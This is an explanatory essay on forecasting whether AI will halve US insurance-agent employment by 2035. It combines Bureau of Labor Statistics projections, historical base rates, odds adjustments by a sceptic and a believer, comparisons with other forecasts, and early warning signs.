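The count comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections table, which shows 572,600 jobs in 2025, including the self-employed. The bureau should publish the 2035 figure in 2036. Job losses from any cause count, so a deep recession could make the forecast come true even if AI had little effect. A forecast of displacement by AI alone should therefore get a slightly lower probability. The bureau sometimes revises its occupational categories. If it merges insurance agents with another group before 2035 and publishes no figure for the old category, the fair course is to cancel the question.

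The number of agents would have to fall by 6.7 percent a year to halve in ten years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 43,100 openings a year, only about 1,900 of them from growth. The other 41,200, equal to 7.2 percent of all the jobs, come from agents retiring or changing occupation. If agencies had stopped replacing these agents in 2025, about 271,000 jobs would be left in 2035, just under the threshold. If they stop in 2028, about 340,000 would be left. Halving therefore requires an almost complete end to hiring, or agents leaving faster than usual. Faster departures are quite possible because agents are paid largely by commission, and those who can't make sales tend to quit before anyone dismisses them.

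### Choosing a base rate

None of the six old trades had lost half its jobs after about ten years, which gives an estimated 13 percent chance of such a loss under Laplace's formula. Six cases are too few to rely on, but Michael Handel followed 669 occupations from 1999 to 2018 for a 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics article. He found that 21 of them, or 3 percent, shrank by at least half per decade. Only one of the 104 occupations that started with more than 250,000 jobs shrank that fast.

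Insurance agents are not a typical occupation, though, because people expect computers to replace them. Handel also listed 27 occupations that well-known works on automation had named as vulnerable, and had figures for 26 of them from 2008 to 2018. One of the 26 lost half its jobs. The number of telemarketers fell by 51 percent, though the bureau had projected a fall of 11 percent, and its researchers mostly blamed do-not-call lists and caller ID. Adding these 26 cases to the six old trades gives one in 32:

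base rate = (1 + 1)/(32 + 2) = 5.9 percent, or about 6 percent.

This rate may be a little high, since some writers chose their examples late in the decade, when they could already see which jobs were disappearing.

### Whether the old record applies

A base rate of 6 percent is a fair starting point only if AI affects agents in roughly the way that earlier computers affected the occupations in the sample. There is a good case that it will. In the past, whether technology could do an occupation's tasks did not determine how many people worked in it. Comparison sites have produced life insurance quotes in seconds since 1996, and the country now has more insurance agents than it did then. Radiology is a more recent example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, thought the outlook for radiologists' jobs over the next five to ten years was very poor. Handel cites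 many papers in which software read medical images as well as specialists or better. Yet the number of American radiologists treating patients rose slightly, from 36,493 in 2016 to 37,068 in 2019.

Most of what protected insurance agents still exists. Insurers pay their commissions, and many would risk losing customers if they stopped selling through agents. Every state requires agents to be licensed, with separate licences for life and health insurance and for property and casualty insurance. If an agency sells a family the wrong flood cover, the family may be able to sue it. Agents also help customers with claims, and someone whose house has burned down may badly want to speak to a person.

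Agencies have been slow to reorganise around AI as well. Recamara (2026) reports in *Independent agency revenue rose at three in four firms* that the share of independent agencies using AI rose from 15 to 46 percent in two years. But Sellers (2026) found in *Agents are using AI. Their agencies mostly aren't* that few agencies had formally adopted it, even though most agents used it at work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says that technology has tended to change occupations gradually, because employers need time to work out how to use it.

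The case against applying the record is that AI can now do much of the work the internet left to agents. The internet moved information and execution online, but agents kept advice, negotiation and awkward cases. A chatbot can now read a home insurance policy, ask about the house and explain what the policy leaves out. An AI agent can fill in several insurers' forms, answer a query about the age of the roof, and shop around again next year. The agents' past survival does not answer this objection, because the explanation that best fitted the old cases was that customers keep an intermediary for work they can't easily do with a computer. If AI does that work, the same explanation implies that agents will lose their jobs.

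Recamara (2026), in *Moody's*, describes a July 2026 report in which the credit-rating agency Moody's named the retail sale of property and casualty insurance as the line of financial business most exposed to AI in the near term. The sales are numerous and routine, and the products are much alike. Moody's expects that customers will be able to compare products, assess risks and get advice without a financial firm, but also that better tools will bring in some new demand. The report covers firms' finances and does not forecast headcount.

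*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) scores occupations by their exposure to AI agents, and none reaches its high-risk threshold of 0.65 by 2030. Credit analysts in the San Francisco Bay Area tie for the highest score, 0.47. But the model gives lower scores to tasks that involve coordinating with people or handling exceptions, on the grounds that AI agents do not yet complete them alone. The scores are therefore of little use to anyone who expects agents to do so by 2030.

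People may also want a human no matter what the software can do. Yann Riviere, a professional forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Services Sales Representatives*, doubts that trust and persuasion will protect salespeople, and guesses that AI is already more persuasive than some of them. Business customers seem harder for AI to win over. Snape (2026), in *AI shopping agents are coming for personal lines. Is small commercial next?*, reports an analyst's view that AI could take the simplest small-business accounts, but that business owners have been surprisingly reluctant to give up human advice.

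The record of past forecasts is therefore a better guide to how slowly payment, law and habit change than to which work needs a person. This justifies starting from 6 percent and being willing to revise it substantially.

### Too slow on AI, too fast on jobs

How far to move the probability depends partly on how well people have forecast AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

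Some of the errors were very large. Todd had expected AI to solve 32 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94 percent by September. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd and most other forecasters did correctly expect no large effect on employment by now.

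A forecaster can be too slow about AI and too fast about job losses at the same time, because a forecast of job losses combines two separate judgments:

chance that jobs halve = chance that AI can do most of the work × chance that jobs halve if it can.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40 percent chance that AI will be able to do most of an agent's work by 2030, and a 50 percent chance that, if so, the number of jobs will halve by 2035. Multiplying these gives a forecast of 20 percent, ignoring the small chance that the jobs halve for some other reason. If the right figures were 90 percent and 10 percent, the forecast should have been 9 percent. Hers was more than twice that, even though she greatly underestimated the technology. *Position* (2026) recommends forecasting capability, adoption, changes in how people work and effects on the whole economy separately, which would show where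 such a forecast went wrong.

Todd's review is a reason to raise the first of her two numbers. It helps little with the second, because 18 months is too short to learn how employers and customers will respond to systems this new.

### Adjusting the odds

Adding percentage points to a probability can push it past 100 percent, so it is safer to convert it to odds, multiply, and convert back:

odds = p/(1 − p), and p = odds/(1 + odds).

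A probability of 6 percent gives odds of 0.06/0.94, or 0.064. The table shows the adjustments that a sceptic and a believer in rapid job losses might make.

| Difference from the old cases | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| AI can advise, negotiate and handle exceptions | ×2 | ×5 |
| AI is improving and spreading faster than earlier technology | ×1 | ×3 |
| Licences, liability and insurers' dependence on agents | ×0.5 | ×1 |
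| The number of agents has been growing | ×0.5 | ×0.7 |
| Combined adjustment | ×0.5 | ×10.5 |
| Odds after adjustment | 0.032 | 0.67 |
| Probability that the number halves by 2035 | 3% | 40% |

These multipliers are judgments, but we can still ask whether they are sensible. Multiplying the odds by 5 raises the probability from 6 percent to 24 percent. The believer therefore thinks that if earlier computers had been able to give advice, about 24 in every 100 threatened occupations, rather than 6, would have halved in a decade. The sceptic thinks most customers would have kept their agents anyway. The believer makes no adjustment for licences because Handel's list already included licensed occupations, such as lawyers and surgeons.

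Some evidence supports the last adjustment. Five of Handel's 26 occupations shrank by a fifth or more between 2008 and 2018, and all five had also shrunk in the decade before. Employment of insurance agents has been growing, but that is not much of a guarantee, because travel agencies were adding jobs until 1997.

The believer may also be counting the same thing twice, since AI's rapid improvement is one reason it can now give advice. Cutting the second multiplier from 3 to 1.5 would lower the believer's answer from 40 to 25 percent. But someone who expects AI to outperform people at nearly all office work within two or three years could reasonably go above 40 percent.

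The forecast should give the range, 3 to 40 percent, and the multipliers behind it. Much of that range comes from disagreement about whether customers will accept advice from software, which a midpoint of about 20 percent would hide.

### Checking against other forecasts

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, forecasts employment of services sales representatives, a government category that includes insurance, securities, advertising and travel agents. On 5 December 2026, the median forecast on its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* was a 9 percent fall between 2025 and 2035, with a one-in-four chance of a fall of more than 27 percent and a one-in-four chance of a rise of more than 3 percent.

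Those figures give a rough probability that employment will halve. The lower quartile is 18.4 percentage points below the median. If the lower half of the forecast follows a normal curve, the standard deviation is 18.4/0.674, or about 27 points. A 50 percent fall is 41 points below the median, or about 1.5 standard deviations, so the chance of a fall at least that large is about 7 percent. A single occupation usually varies more than a group, so the figure for insurance agents might be nearer 10 percent. But the forecasters may think insurance agents are safer than the rest of the group, since one factor they list in Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as services sales representatives* is that insurance sales "may retain human value".

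Another check uses scenarios. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14 percent chance to exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030 and 47 percent to moderate progress, which leaves 39 percent for something slower. Suppose the chance that insurance agents halve is 40 percent, 6 percent and 2 percent in those three cases:

0.14 × 40 + 0.47 × 6 + 0.39 × 2 = 9 percent.

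Todd's review suggests that the economists may have given too little weight to rapid progress. With weights of 50, 40 and 10 percent, the estimate rises to 23 percent.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 3 percent growth, so the number would halve only if that projection were 53 percentage points too high. The bureau's largest overestimate for 2008–18 among Handel's 26 occupations was 47 points, for surgeons, which is 6 points smaller.

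All these checks fall within the range of 3 to 40 percent, mostly in the lower half. They are not fully independent, because the forecasters read much of the same news and research.

### A smaller fall or a later date

The same procedure gives very different answers to questions that sound similar. A fall of 20 percent by 2035 would take the number of agents below about 458,000. Five of Handel's 26 occupations fell that far in a decade, but of the six old trades, only travel agents did. With six cases in 32, Laplace's formula gives a probability of 21 percent.

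The sources disagree more about halving by 2045. In Handel's full set of 669 occupations, 12 percent shrank by at least 30 percent per decade, a rate that would roughly halve an occupation in twenty years. The six old trades gave a probability of 25 or 38 percent after about 25 years, depending on the survey used for stockbrokers. The table uses 20 percent as a compromise and applies the same multipliers as before.

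| Question | Base rate | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down by half in 2035 | 6% | 3% | 40% |
| Down by 20 percent in 2035 | 21% | 12% | 74% |
| Down by half in 2045 | 20% | 11% | 72% |

The believer thinks a 20 percent fall in the number by 2035 is more likely than not, but doesn't think the same of a 50 percent fall. A headline that AI "will devastate insurance agents" could mean either. The Metaculus figures for the wider group imply about a one in three chance of a 20 percent fall, which is between the sceptic's answer and the believer's.

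The 2045 row is the least reliable. Over twenty years, legislators could rewrite the licensing laws, and most of today's agents will have retired. The sceptic should probably use a larger multiplier for what AI can do, because it has ten more years to improve.

### Early signs

If the number of insurance agents fell steadily to half by 2035, it would be about 534,000 in 2026, 498,000 in 2027 and 405,000 in 2030. The Bureau of Labor Statistics will publish its next projections in 2027, which should include the count for 2026. The decline could start late. A forecaster quoted by Metaculus points out that photographic process workers lost half their jobs in five years, between 2010 and 2015. But if there are still 572,600 insurance agents in 2030, the number would have to fall by 13 percent a year to halve by 2035.

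It helps to decide beforehand how much a new figure should change the forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the occupation will halve by 2035, and she is waiting for the 2028 count. She thinks a fall of at least 10 percent by 2028 has a 60 percent chance if the occupation is going to halve, and a 10 percent chance if it isn't. If the fall happens, she multiplies her odds by 60/10, and her probability of halving rises to 40 percent. If it doesn't, she multiplies her original odds by 40/90, and her probability drops to about 5 percent.

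Other signs may come sooner than the official count:

- **New licences.** Agencies would probably stop hiring beginners before they lost established agents, who earn commission when customers renew. A steep drop in the number of people passing state licensing exams would be a bad sign.
- **Agents' share of premiums.** Independent agents wrote 87.7 percent of American commercial premiums last year, according to Lucas (2026), in *The broker is not going anywhere*. Their share of car and home insurance is more likely to drop first, followed by their share of the simplest small-business policies.
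- **Sales without a licensed person.** If a state lets software sell insurance on its own, or an AI company accepts liability for bad advice, the sceptic should drop the adjustment for licences and liability. That alone would double the sceptic's odds.
- **Customers per agent.** Revenue rose at three in four independent agencies while their use of AI was tripling. If revenue keeps rising as staff numbers fall, each agent is handling more business, and healthy agencies will be a poor guide to jobs.

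Some developments would make it less likely that agents will disappear. For example, AI shopping tools might start sending customers to local agents for a fee, much as Zillow sends home buyers to real estate agents.

### Common mistakes

Counting firms as if they were jobs can easily give the wrong answer. Mergers could halve the number of insurance agencies without any agent losing a job, and the number of car dealerships has already fallen without reducing the number of people they employ.

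Agents' survival so far also does not prove that they will continue to survive. One person may believe that customers will always want a human agent, and another that they wanted one only because computers could not give advice. Both would have expected insurance agents to survive the web, so the agents' survival does not show which person is right.

Fees can also fall even if the amount of work doesn't. If the average commission on car insurance dropped from 8 to 6 percent while premiums rose by a third, agencies would collect as much money as before and might have just as many customers to look after.
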